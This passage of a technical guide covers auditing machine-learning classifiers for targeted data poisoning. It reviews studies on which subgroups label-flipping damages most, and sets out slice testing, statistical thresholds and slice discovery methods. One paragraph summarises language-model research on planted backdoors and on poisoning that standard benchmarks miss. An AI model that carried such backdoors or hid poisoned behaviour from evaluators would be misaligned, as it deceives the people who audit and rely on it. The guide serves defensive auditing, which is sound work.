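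Rose and colleagues also looked for a property of the data that an auditor could use to identify vulnerable groups. Their census groups contained only people who earned $50,000 or less. Among selected groups of similar size that the model classified perfectly before the attack, groups were easier to damage when many people with the same attributes earned more than $50,000. This makes sense because those people already have the label the attacker wants. But groups still varied widely in how easy they were to damage when 20% to 30% of the people with their attributes were high earners, so this is only a rough guide.

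The researchers tested only linear models, and they measured how hard each group was to damage using the best attacks available to them. A group that looked hard to damage may be vulnerable to a better attack.

### Larger models and mid-sized groups

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments in 2024 to test whether larger models are easier to poison in this way. They used UCI Adult, CivilComments (269,037 internet comments labelled toxic or not) and CelebA (162,770 photographs of celebrities). They used annotations to define every group. One group, for example, was non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists. They reversed the labels of existing records instead of adding new ones, so two thirds of the group's labels were false at α = 2.

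At that rate, the relative increase in target damage from the smallest model to the largest was 89% on UCI Adult, 45% on CivilComments and 22% on CelebA. At α = 1, the increases were 82%, 27% and zero, respectively.

Their explanation is that larger models memorise more. A small model has to use a simple boundary, which the correct labels of neighbouring groups help to hold in place. A large model can bend its boundary around a single group and learn the false labels there. They showed this on artificial data, where poisoning barely moved the boundary of a simple linear classifier but greatly distorted that of a two-layer network. Learning rare groups separately also helps a model get them right when the labels are true, so using a smaller model as a defence lowers accuracy. In the face experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, poisoning damaged the small model less, but its accuracy before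 any attack was 84.6%, against 96.3% for the large one.

Model size mattered most for mid-sized groups. Gupta and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT, and the clearest case was the group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, on which BERT Tiny lost 2 points and BERT Medium lost 82. On the largest groups, the damage was about the same for all models, because the false labels made up a substantial part of the dataset. The smallest annotated groups barely changed at any model size, with average damage of 4 points in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA.

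That last result seems to conflict with the other two studies. Rose and colleagues found that size did not matter, and Jagielski and colleagues badly damaged a group of 29 faces. Part of the disagreement comes from how each team measured damage. Gupta and colleagues set the number of false labels in proportion to the group, so a group of 5,541 comments received about 18 times as many as the group of 314. That design itself produces some link between size and damage. Rose and colleagues instead increased the number of poisoned records until the attack worked. Jagielski and colleagues chose their 29 faces as the worst of 100 clusters, in a training set of only 7,000. It would be unwise to assume that small groups are safe.

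Damage also varied by dataset, and Gupta and colleagues conjecture that it is greater when the input reveals group membership more directly. For groups making up about 3% of the training data, the largest model lost up to 80 points on UCI Adult, where race, gender and education are columns in the table. It lost about 35 on CivilComments, where particular words mark the group, and about 25 on CelebA, where the model has to infer age or hair colour from the picture. The three datasets also differ in other ways.

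### Damage outside the targeted group

An attack on one group can hurt similar groups. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues trained a model to detect signs of pneumonia in 26,684 chest X-rays. For each of 17 groups defined by sex, age or both, they changed between 5% and 100% of the positive labels to "no finding". They then gave each group a vulnerability score, which measures how quickly the gap between the group's rate of missed cases and the model's overall rate widens as more labels are changed.

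Among age groups, patients up to 20 were the most vulnerable, with a score of 3.85, and those aged 40 to 60 were the least, with 0.94. Poisoning the labels of patients aged 60 to 80 produced a score of 2.54 for that group and 1.74 for the 40-to-60 group. False labels on female patients up to 20 mostly harmed male patients of the same age, who scored 1.99, while the female patients scored −0.18. An auditor who finds a failing slice should therefore also check the training labels of the groups that most resemble it.

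Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the attacks left overall performance unaffected. That is plausible for small groups but not for all female patients, because missing many more of their cases would lower the model's overall recall. The score used in the study measures the gap between two figures, and that gap can widen while both get worse.

### Evidence from newer models

All of these experiments used models that are small and old by 2026 standards. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that repeated them on classifiers released in 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

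The closest recent experiment is weak evidence. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small network to identify vehicles from street recordings. After he relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars. He reports that overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. But trucks were 2.7% of the recordings, so if the clean model had recognised most of them, accuracy should have fallen by up to 2.6 points unless it improved on other vehicles. He also reports relabelling 192 trucks at the highest poisoning rate, although the training set contained only about 182. The result comes from three training runs and needs an independent check.

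Research on language models mostly concerns backdoors and planted opinions, so it bears on natural groups only indirectly. Here too, larger models tend to be easier to poison, though the results are not uniform. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a finding that a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoning changed attitudes towards more public figures in a 27-billion-parameter model than in smaller versions, but the effects were noisier. By contrast, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In *PoisonForge* (2026), poisoned models scored within one point of the originals on three standard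 benchmarks, so general tests may miss such attacks too.

### Which groups to check first

None of these studies gives a rule reliable enough to let an auditor skip a group. Good past accuracy does not protect a group, since Rose and colleagues damaged many that the clean model had classified perfectly. It makes sense to start with groups that someone has a motive to attack, such as a malware family whose author would profit if a detector missed it, and groups for which errors would be most harmful, such as patients who would be in the most danger if a diagnosis were missed.

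Vulnerability can help order the remaining groups. Groups with a few hundred training records deserve early attention if the model is large, because Gupta and colleagues found the biggest differences between models in groups of that size. Groups that resemble another class also deserve early attention. If the census finding carries over to malware, a malware family that uses the same installer as many harmless programs would be tested before one that looks like nothing else. For language models, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that an attacker may find it easier to saturate the available text in less widely used languages, so those languages are worth testing early.

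A developer with trusted training records can also estimate the loss difference directly by training one model with the group's labels reversed and comparing its loss on the correctly labelled records with that of the ordinary model. If the loss hardly rises, a model can get the group wrong with little effect on its other predictions. The test needs one extra training run per group, which takes little compute for a linear model but often too much for a large network. Nobody has yet shown that the measure works for large networks.

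The auditor should test clusters as well as named groups, because poisoning usually did more damage to clusters in the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues. The auditor should also repeat the tests when the developer moves to a larger model, even if the training data stay the same. When two thirds of the labels on comments about Buddhists were reversed, BERT Tiny would have passed a test on that slice, but BERT Medium, trained on the same records, would have failed it.

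## Choosing slices and testing the model on each

An audit of a trained model starts with a written list of slices. The auditor then collects trusted test examples for each slice, sets a minimum score, runs the model and checks which slices fall short. Auditors should settle the list and the minimum scores before running the model, because anyone who has seen the results can usually choose slices and scores that let the model pass.

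### Listing candidate slices

Developers tend to use slices that are easy to compute. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where developers share evaluation results. Nearly all of the 17 slicing criteria they found came from existing annotations or a few lines of code, such as code that measures a text's length. An attacker may pick a group that no such criterion describes, so an auditor should look for candidate slices in several places.

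| Candidate slices | Reason to include them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Class combined with a recorded attribute, such as malware by family | Cheap to compute, and a failure is easy to interpret | Misses groups that no attribute describes |
| Data source | An attacker may control only one route into the data | One source can cover many unrelated groups |
| Contributor | Narrows the search to one person or account | An attacker can use many accounts |
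| Arrival date | Poisoned records may arrive together | A patient attacker can spread them out |
| Groups an attacker would gain from harming | Covers the failures most likely to be deliberate | Relies on guessing the attacker's motive |
| Clusters in the model's internal representation | Needs no annotations | Hard to name, so hard to collect new examples for |

Source, contributor and arrival date describe training records, so the auditor cannot use them directly to select examples from a separately collected test set. The auditor has to translate them into groups of inputs. If one account supplied most of the training records for two malware families, for example, the auditor should test the model on trusted files from those families.

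Jagielski and colleagues used clusters to choose groups to attack, but their results can also help auditors choose slices. They reduced the small photograph model's representation of each image to 10 numbers before clustering. Clusters based on the network's last layer lost an average of 32.7 points in the five worst cases, while clusters based on the raw pixels lost 18.7. An auditor looking for vulnerable groups should therefore start with the last layer. Using 50, 200 or 400 clusters instead of 100 made little difference to the damage, but with 400, some clusters had no test examples.

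Some groups are easy to describe but hard to select with code. Yang and colleagues tried to find hotel reviews that mention location. Searching for the word "location" found 6% of them, and a longer list of phrases, written after reading many of the reviews, found 65%. Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about each text. They estimate that selecting one slice from 6,000 online comments costs between $0.26 and $9.56 with SemSlicer, compared with $432 for paid annotators.

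Yang and colleagues scored the slices by F1, which combines the share of selected texts that belong in the slice with the share of the slice that the tool finds. The best setup averaged 75.9% over 26 slices. Testing on its slices still revealed all seven groups on which the models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. F1 was lower for rare groups, such as comments that mention men (2.5% of the set), where it was between 5% and 32% depending on the setup. Texts that do not belong in a slice also make any damage to that group look smaller.

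### Combinations of attributes

An attacker can also target a combination of attributes, such as one malware family packed with a particular tool. Testing on a slice that contains the whole family may then miss most of the damage.

Errors on different combinations of attributes can also cancel out. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so neither attribute alone reveals the problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments in which common fairness methods often met their targets on single attributes but still left substantial gaps on combinations.

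Testing every combination of attributes becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups if each group specifies all ten, and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 if groups can leave any of them unspecified, counting the whole population as one group.

The examples run out even sooner. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Gender, age band and ethnicity together define just 32 groups, and eight of them have fewer than ten patients.

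A workable list therefore includes every attribute on its own but only some combinations. The best combinations to include are those an attacker would benefit from harming and those whose training records came mostly from one contributor.

### Building the trusted test set

A result from Jagielski and colleagues shows why the audit needs information from outside the training data. Suppose a learning method decides how to treat each subpopulation using only the records in it. With n records and k subpopulations, the smallest has at most n/k records. An attacker can add the same number with the opposite label, and the method then cannot tell which half is genuine. They prove that under an attack of this size, every such method returns the model it would have learned without the attack less than half the time.

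The proof covers only fully automatic defences, and real networks may not treat subpopulations as separately as the models in the proof do. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that developers could still defend a model by using a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, provided they know which groups an attacker might target.

For a malware detector, the developer's analysts could collect and label files from customers' machines. They also need to assign each file to its slice themselves. If they take family names from a shared service that the attacker can influence, some of the attacked files may be put in the wrong slice even though the analysts correctly labelled them malicious.

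Random sampling provides too few examples of rare groups. If a family makes up 1% of malicious files, collecting 150 examples of it at random requires labelling about 15,000 malicious files. The auditor should instead set a target for each slice and collect examples until it is met (stratified sampling). Because the resulting test set overrepresents rare families, the auditor should estimate overall recall by weighting each family's recall by that family's share of malware in real use.

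Near-copies can make a slice look larger than it is. An auditor learns little more from twenty files built from two versions of the same program than from two files. The auditor should also remove test files that closely match training records, because the model may have memorised them.

Labelling 150 files in each of 200 slices, or 30,000 files in total, would take 5,000 hours at an assumed ten minutes per file. Most auditors will have to reserve large samples for the slices where failure would do the most harm and accept about 20 examples from each of the others.

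Synthetic examples could fill some of the gaps. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) used generated data to estimate a model's performance on combinations of attributes in census records. Its estimates were much closer to the true values than those from the real test data alone, which the study used only for groups with at least 100 examples. In a poisoning audit, auditors would have to train the generator only on trusted records, because one trained on the suspect data could reproduce the attacker's labels.

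### Choosing what to compare with

To judge whether a recall of 88% on one family is low, the auditor needs a baseline. One option is to test an earlier version of the model on the same slices. This takes little work if the developer has kept one, and it shows which slices have got worse. But if the earlier model learned from the same poisoned records, both will fail on the attacked family and the comparison will show no change. The auditor should therefore choose a version trained before the developer began using the suspect source. An earlier model is also a poor baseline for families that appeared after it was trained.

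The developer can instead train a second model with the current code and settings but without the newest data, or without one contributor's records. If the second model does better on a family, the excluded records are a likely cause, since honest records of a family seldom make a model worse at recognising it. This takes at least one extra training run, preferably several, because results vary between runs. The comparison is less useful for new families, since leaving out the newest data may remove nearly all their honest records too.

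A fixed minimum, such as 90% recall on every family, needs no second model and can expose poison that has been in the data for years. However, families that are naturally hard to recognise will fall below the minimum without any attack, and a drop from 99% to 91% will pass. A developer can set a minimum for every slice and also compare the results with an earlier model's to catch large drops that stay above the minimum.

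### Testing 200 slices at once

Suppose the auditor has 20 trusted malicious files for each of 200 families and expects the detector to find 95% of them. The detector will miss one file per family on average, but it will miss more in some families by chance. If the auditor flags a family when a healthy one would do at least that badly less than 5% of the time, the threshold is four misses. A healthy family has a 1.6% chance of four or more misses, so if all 200 families were healthy, about three would still be flagged.

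The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each slice then has to meet a threshold of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. If X is the number of misses in a healthy slice and each file is an independent draw, then

$$\Pr(X \ge m) = \sum_{i=m}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\,0.95^{\,20-i}$$

This comes to 0.00033 for six or more misses, which is just above the threshold, and 0.00003 for seven or more. The auditor therefore flags a slice at seven. The stricter rule makes smaller failures harder to detect:

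| Flag a slice at | False alarms expected in 200 healthy slices | Chance of catching a fall to 85% | Fall to 70% | Fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more misses (no correction) | 3.2 | 35% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 5 or more | 0.5 | 17% | 76% | 99% |
| 6 or more | 0.07 | 7% | 58% | 98% |
| 7 or more (Bonferroni) | 0.007 | 2% | 39% | 94% |

A fall to 20%, as in the earlier malware example, would trigger any of these rules almost every time. But with the Bonferroni correction, a test on 20 examples will usually miss a fall to 70%.

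To find out how many examples a smaller fall requires, the auditor chooses a power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. For a fall from p₀ to p₁, the usual normal approximation is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here z_α is 3.48 for a one-sided threshold of 0.00025, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% then takes about 110 examples per slice. Testing only one slice at the 5% level would take 43.

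The approximation overstates the power here because misses are rare in a healthy slice, which makes their distribution skewed. An exact calculation shows that 110 examples give only about 60% power, and that reaching 80% takes about 150.

Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices to 5%, rather than the chance of even one false alarm. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure calculates a p-value for each slice, which is the probability that a healthy slice would do at least as badly. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k × 0.05/200. The auditor then flags the first k slices.

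This procedure helps more when more slices fail. If only one family has been attacked, it will usually need seven misses to flag that family, the same as Bonferroni. If at least two families have six or more misses, it flags them, and if at least 11 have five or more, it flags all of those. It is therefore most useful when an attack has spread to neighbouring groups or the whole detector is out of date. Unlike Bonferroni's, its guarantee requires the slices to be independent or related in certain ways, which auditors should check if the same files appear in several slices.

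The auditor can also need fewer examples by retesting, which means flagging every slice with four or more misses and collecting new examples for those slices only. With five slices to retest, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, and detecting a fall in recall from 95% to 85% takes about 65 new examples per slice by the normal approximation. This works well for large falls, but the first round would fail to flag about two thirds of the slices whose recall had fallen to 85%.

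These figures assume the auditor knows that a healthy model would find 95% of the family. If that number comes from an earlier model's score on the same 20 files, it is uncertain too. The auditor can then use a paired test, which uses only the files on which the two models disagree. If retraining is equally likely to cause a loss or a gain, the chance that 12 changes are all losses is 1/2¹², or 0.00024. With 20 files, this test needs at least 12 losses to flag a slice, and more if there are any gains. Several clean retraining runs would give a more reliable estimate of normal recall.

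### Estimating recall on small slices

For small slices, some statistical methods use results from other slices to improve the estimate of performance. The simplest estimate is the slice's own average, which is right on average but varies a lot when the slice is small. At the other extreme, the auditor could use the overall average for every slice. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) notes that this estimate varies far less but is biased unless all groups perform equally.

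Shrinkage estimators fall between the two by moving each slice's average towards the overall average. One version that Herlihy and colleagues tested is empirical Bayes:

$$\hat\mu_a = \hat\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a-\hat\mu)$$

Z_a is the recall measured on slice a, and μ̂ is the overall average. σ_a² is the variance that comes from having few examples, and τ² is the variance of true recall between slices. A small slice has a large σ_a², so its estimate moves further towards the average.

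Herlihy and colleagues also developed a structured regression that predicts a group's score from its separate attributes, such as age and gender, plus a term for each full combination. A penalty pushes these terms towards zero unless the data support them. On the diabetes data, both this method and empirical Bayes were much more accurate than averaging each group separately, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer. The regression also gave reliable confidence intervals, up to 20% narrower than the usual ones. *Model-based metrics* (2021) takes a related approach, modelling the scores that the classifier assigns to each example, but in the same tests its intervals missed the true value too often.

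SureMap likewise combines effects for single attributes and their combinations. It can also use results from other organisations that run the same model. Those organisations need to share only the average and number of examples for each group. Khodak and colleagues found that data from even one other organisation improved the estimates.

These methods can be misleading in a poisoning audit because they assume that slices differ by moderate amounts. Suppose recall across healthy families averages 95%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the detector finds 4 of the 20 files in an attacked family. Empirical Bayes with that spread estimates the family's recall at 74%. If the auditor instead calculates the spread from all 200 families, including the attacked one, the estimate is about 49%. Both estimates are far above the measured 20%.

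The auditor should therefore use the raw counts to decide whether to flag a slice. Shrinkage is more useful for estimating what recall to expect. If a family has too little history of its own, the auditor can estimate its normal recall from similar families, leaving out the family's current result, and test the raw number of misses against that estimate.

### Why no efficient method can check every subgroup

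A computer could test a list of 200 slices in moments, but searching every group that a rich set of attributes can define is much harder. Kearns and colleagues studied this problem for fairness audits. Their auditor chooses a family of rules, such as all combinations of yes-or-no attributes, and looks for a group with a large value of

$$\text{group's share of the data} \times \text{gap between the group's rate and the overall rate}$$

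The rate can be the share of people the classifier accepts or the share of negative examples it wrongly flags. The same method works for missed positives if the group's share counts only its positive examples.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance, if one exists, even though no rule predicts them perfectly. The problems are connected because a rule that picks out a group with unusually many errors also helps predict where the model will err.

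Computer scientists believe that weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple rules such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Under standard assumptions, there are datasets on which no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of data, since with d attributes and 2^d groups, the number of records needed to estimate all the groups' values to a given precision grows only in proportion to d.

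Auditing can remain hard even if real data are better behaved than the worst case. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, studied attributes that follow a Gaussian distribution and groups that lie on one side of a flat boundary. Under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any useful audit of all such groups. They found an efficient approximate method for boundaries that pass through the centre of the data, but each of those groups contains half the population, so the method would not help an auditor looking for a small malware family.

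In practice, Kearns and colleagues use ordinary regression as a shortcut. To adapt their search to a malware audit, the auditor marks each malicious test file with 1 if the detector missed it and 0 if it didn't, then fits a linear regression that predicts the mark from the file's attributes. Files with a predicted miss rate above the overall rate form the candidate group. The auditor measures the gap for that group, then repeats the search to look for a group with an unusually low miss rate.

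Their full algorithm also repairs the classifier. In each round, a "Learner" trains a classifier that balances its errors against penalties for the groups already found. An "Auditor" then searches for the group with the largest violation, averaged over all classifiers trained so far, and adds a penalty for it. They tested the algorithm by predicting which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, and defined groups by 18 attributes, mostly about race. Most runs had largely settled after 6,000 rounds. The classifiers ranged from 12% error with a violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation that the search could find.

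Kearns and colleagues calculated these results on the training data, so they do not show whether the results for these groups would be similar on new examples. Hsu and colleagues also point out that the regression shortcut is not guaranteed to find a failing group, even if one exists.

Multiplying by group size is another drawback for a poisoning audit, because it makes a large gap in a small group look small. In the earlier malware example, the attacked family was 0.1% of all test files, and its miss rate was about 74 points above the overall rate. Multiplying the two gives about 0.0007, well below the 0.029 allowed in the crime experiment. Kearns and colleagues include group size because nobody can reliably measure a gap on a tiny group. An auditor worried about small target groups should collect more examples of each and test each group separately.

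### Common mistakes

A slice can be too coarse to reveal an attack. If an attacker targets a fifth of a family and recall on those files falls from 95% to 20%, recall on the whole family falls only to 80%. With 20 test files from the family and the Bonferroni threshold, the auditor has about a 9% chance of noticing the drop. A separate slice of 20 files from the attacked fifth would almost certainly be flagged.

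A slice can also have too few examples for a pass to mean anything. With 20 files and the same threshold, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if recall drops to about 58% or lower. In some of Herlihy and colleagues' results for diabetes patients, the confidence intervals for missed cases were so wide that the data were inconclusive, and they warn against reading those results as evidence of equal performance. For every slice, an audit report should therefore give the number of examples and the smallest fall the audit could reliably detect. Some evaluators drop small groups or combine them into a category called "other", which can remove the attacked group from the results.

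The third mistake is to change the slices or thresholds after seeing the results. Suppose the detector misses 7 of 20 files in one family, enough to flag it, and 1 of 20 in a similar family. If somebody then decides that the two are one family, the merged family has 8 misses out of 40. The probability of that in a healthy slice is 0.0007, above the 0.00025 threshold, so the merged family passes.

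Changing the audit after seeing the results can also create false alarms. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect classifier fails on the group made up of everyone it misclassified. An auditor who notices a pattern in the errors has a reason to investigate, but the same errors can't confirm it. The auditor needs to write the pattern down as a rule and test it on new examples. To guard against both problems, the auditor should record the slices, sample sizes and thresholds before running the model, then publish the results for every recorded slice.

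## Searching for damaged groups that nobody named

An attacker may choose a group that nobody has listed, such as a cluster in a network's internal representation. To find such a group, an auditor can run the model on trusted examples and use a program to look for patterns in the errors.

### The slice discovery problem

A slice discovery method takes a trained model h and a set of labelled examples, and returns one or more slicing functions g. Each function returns 1 for examples inside the slice and 0 for the rest, like the attacker's filter F, except that the auditor doesn't know F and has to search for it. Yu and colleagues require the average loss ℓ inside the slice to exceed the overall average by a margin ε:

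$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\mid g(x,y)=1\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big] + \varepsilon$$

This condition alone is too easy to meet, because the set of all misclassified examples satisfies it. The slice must also be coherent, meaning its members share something a person could recognise. Methods differ mainly in how they measure coherence.

The search needs examples that the model did not train on, because a network that has fitted its training set makes almost no errors on it to cluster. Any errors that remain may be on correctly labeled records from the attacked group, because their labels contradict the poisoned ones.

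The auditor also needs a large random sample, because collecting extra examples of a rare group works only once somebody has named it. If a group makes up 0.1% of malicious files, a random sample of 5,000 malicious files will contain about five of its members, too few for any search to find reliably.

### Searching combinations of attributes

For data in tables, a slice can be a short rule such as "scripts that arrived by email". Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, which searches such rules from the simplest to the most complex. It compares the losses in a slice S with those in the rest of the data, S′, by computing an effect size:

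$$\varphi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\text{mean loss}(S)-\text{mean loss}(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

The denominator contains the variances of the individual losses. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Slice Finder begins with slices defined by a single attribute. If a slice's effect size reaches a threshold T, the program tests whether the difference is statistically significant, correcting for the number of tests. It reports the slices that pass and adds one more attribute to those that fail. It never splits a slice it has reported, which shortens the search and keeps the rules simple.

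An invented example shows what this can hide. A detector runs on 1,000 malicious files, which are programs, documents and scripts that arrived by email or from the web. It misses 24 of the 40 scripts sent by email (60%), but only 5% of the files in every other combination of file type and source.

| Slice | Files | Missed | Miss rate | Effect size | SliceLine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | −0.21 | −0.32 |
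| Documents | 260 | 13 | 5.0% | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Scripts | 140 | 29 | 20.7% | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| Email | 400 | 42 | 10.5% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Web | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Scripts sent by email | 40 | 24 | 60.0% | 1.45 | 5.77 |

With T = 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some experiments, Slice Finder reports "scripts" and never tests scripts sent by email separately. The auditor would see a miss rate of 20.7% and might suspect all scripts, although the detector handles scripts from the web normally. With T = 0.5, no single attribute passes, so Slice Finder tests pairs of attributes and finds the damaged group. An auditor should try several thresholds, or split every reported slice by the remaining attributes.

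Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to Slice Finder for this reason. Their method gives every slice a score and finds the highest-scoring slices, however many attributes they combine. For a dataset of n examples and a slice of |S| examples, the score is

$$\text{score} = \omega\left(\frac{\text{mean error in } S}{\text{overall mean error}}-1\right)-(1-\omega)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

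The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. The weight ω, which the paper calls α, sets the balance between them. The table uses ω = 0.95, and scripts sent by email rank first.

SliceLine avoids checking every combination by calculating the highest score each could reach. Adding an attribute can only remove examples from a slice, so any combination that includes documents has at most 13 missed files. If a slice must contain at least 32 files, none of these combinations can score above 2.90. If the auditor wants only the worst slice and has already found one that scores 5.77, the program can skip every larger combination that includes documents. Unlike a search that stops early, this pruning never discards a slice that belongs in the result.

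Two settings matter in a poisoning audit. The published algorithm lists 0.5 as the default for ω, but at that value the score reduces to

$$\text{score} = \frac{n}{2|S|}\,(f-1)$$

where f is the slice's share of all errors. Since f cannot exceed 1, the score is never positive, and SliceLine returns only slices with positive scores. The auditor has to choose a higher weight.

The other setting is the minimum slice size. Sagadeeva and Boehm suggest 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. With that minimum, SliceLine would skip the malware family in the earlier example, even though the detector missed 16 of its 20 files. Lowering the minimum brings such groups back into the search, along with more slices that look bad by chance. Sliceline, an open-source Python library, implements the method and takes a table of attributes and a list of the model's errors as input.

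Rare attribute values can also disappear before the search starts. Slice Finder keeps the most frequent values of an attribute and puts the rest into one "other" category. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a later method for tabular data, does the same. If the attribute is the malware family, the attacked family may end up in a category with hundreds of unpoisoned ones.

Slice Finder and AutoSlicer can both compare two models slice by slice, so the auditor can use them to search for groups on which the new model does worse than a model trained before the suspect data was added.

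Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder by picking random slices and flipping each label in them with 50% probability. Searching combinations of feature values recovered the affected examples more accurately than training a decision tree on the errors, because a tree cannot return overlapping slices. Ordinary clustering did much worse because it grouped similar examples without considering the model's errors. In the artificial part of the test, the researchers changed the labels but not the model, so the result measures how well each method finds concentrated errors, whatever their cause.

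### Domino: grouping images by content and error

A photograph or a paragraph doesn't come with a table of attributes. Programs usually convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings that place images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".

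Domino has three steps. It computes an embedding z for each input, then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group j has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels y and a typical mix of predictions ŷ. The program adjusts the groups to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

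A larger γ gives more weight to labels and predictions, which favours groups where the model makes one kind of error, while a smaller γ favours groups whose members look alike. Ordinary clustering would use only the embeddings, so it might put recognised and missed files in the same group.

In the last step, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. Subtracting the class average keeps Domino from describing every group of missed dogs as "dog".

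Domino needs only the model's predictions, so an outside auditor can use it without access to the model's parameters. For inputs such as program files, where a joint embedding with text may not exist, the auditor can fit the mixture model to another embedding and leave out the description.

### Manifold compactness

Yu and colleagues measure coherence by counting links between neighbours. They argue that images and texts occupy a curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space, so the straight-line distance between two points can be misleading. They approximate the surface by linking each example to its k nearest neighbours. If q_ij is 1 when j is among the nearest neighbours of i, and 0 otherwise, the manifold compactness of a slice is

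$$MC(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S} q_{ij}$$

Compactness is the average number of neighbours that a member has inside the slice. Ten images with 40 neighbour links between them have a compactness of 4. If the images were scattered across the dataset, their compactness would be close to zero.

Their search method gives each example a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to maximise

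$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}$$

The first sum is larger when the weight falls on examples with a high loss, and the second is larger when it falls on examples that are neighbours. The weights cannot add up to more than a set share of the dataset, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the auditor removes these examples and runs the search again.

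The auditor has to choose the slice's size in advance. If the attacked group is smaller than the slice, the program fills the remaining places with other examples, which makes the damage look less severe. Trying several sizes helps, but it produces more candidates to check.

Because the method uses losses instead of predicted classes, it also works for tasks such as locating pedestrians in street scenes. In a set of online comments, it found a slice of toxic comments on which the classifier was 25.2% accurate, compared with 61.2% for all toxic comments. Many comments in that slice expressed support for minority groups.

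### How often the methods recover known slices

To test a search method, researchers need models with weak groups they already know about. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made a subclass rare in the training data. In others, they linked the class to an irrelevant feature or mislabeled up to 30% of a subclass. They kept a trained model only if its accuracy on the chosen group was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. They also added simulated models and chose where the errors would fall.

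Domino identified the known slice in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the slice's correct name first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

Embeddings from the classifier's own last layer did nearly 15 points worse than embeddings from separate networks on photographs with trained models. Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, had found that clusters from the last layer were the most vulnerable to poisoning. An auditor can use the last layer to pick groups worth testing and a separately trained network to look for damage. Poison may have taught the audited model to represent the attacked files like harmless ones, so its own embedding could hide them among correctly classified files.

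Yu and colleagues ran four methods on 886 public cases from the same benchmark. The table shows precision at 10, the percentage of the ten highest-ranked examples that belonged to the known slice.

| Method | Irrelevant feature | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

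Ten good examples may be enough to suggest what a group has in common, but not to find all its members. Manifold compactness scored only 38.4% on the cases with wrong labels when measured by average precision, which accounts for the whole ranking.

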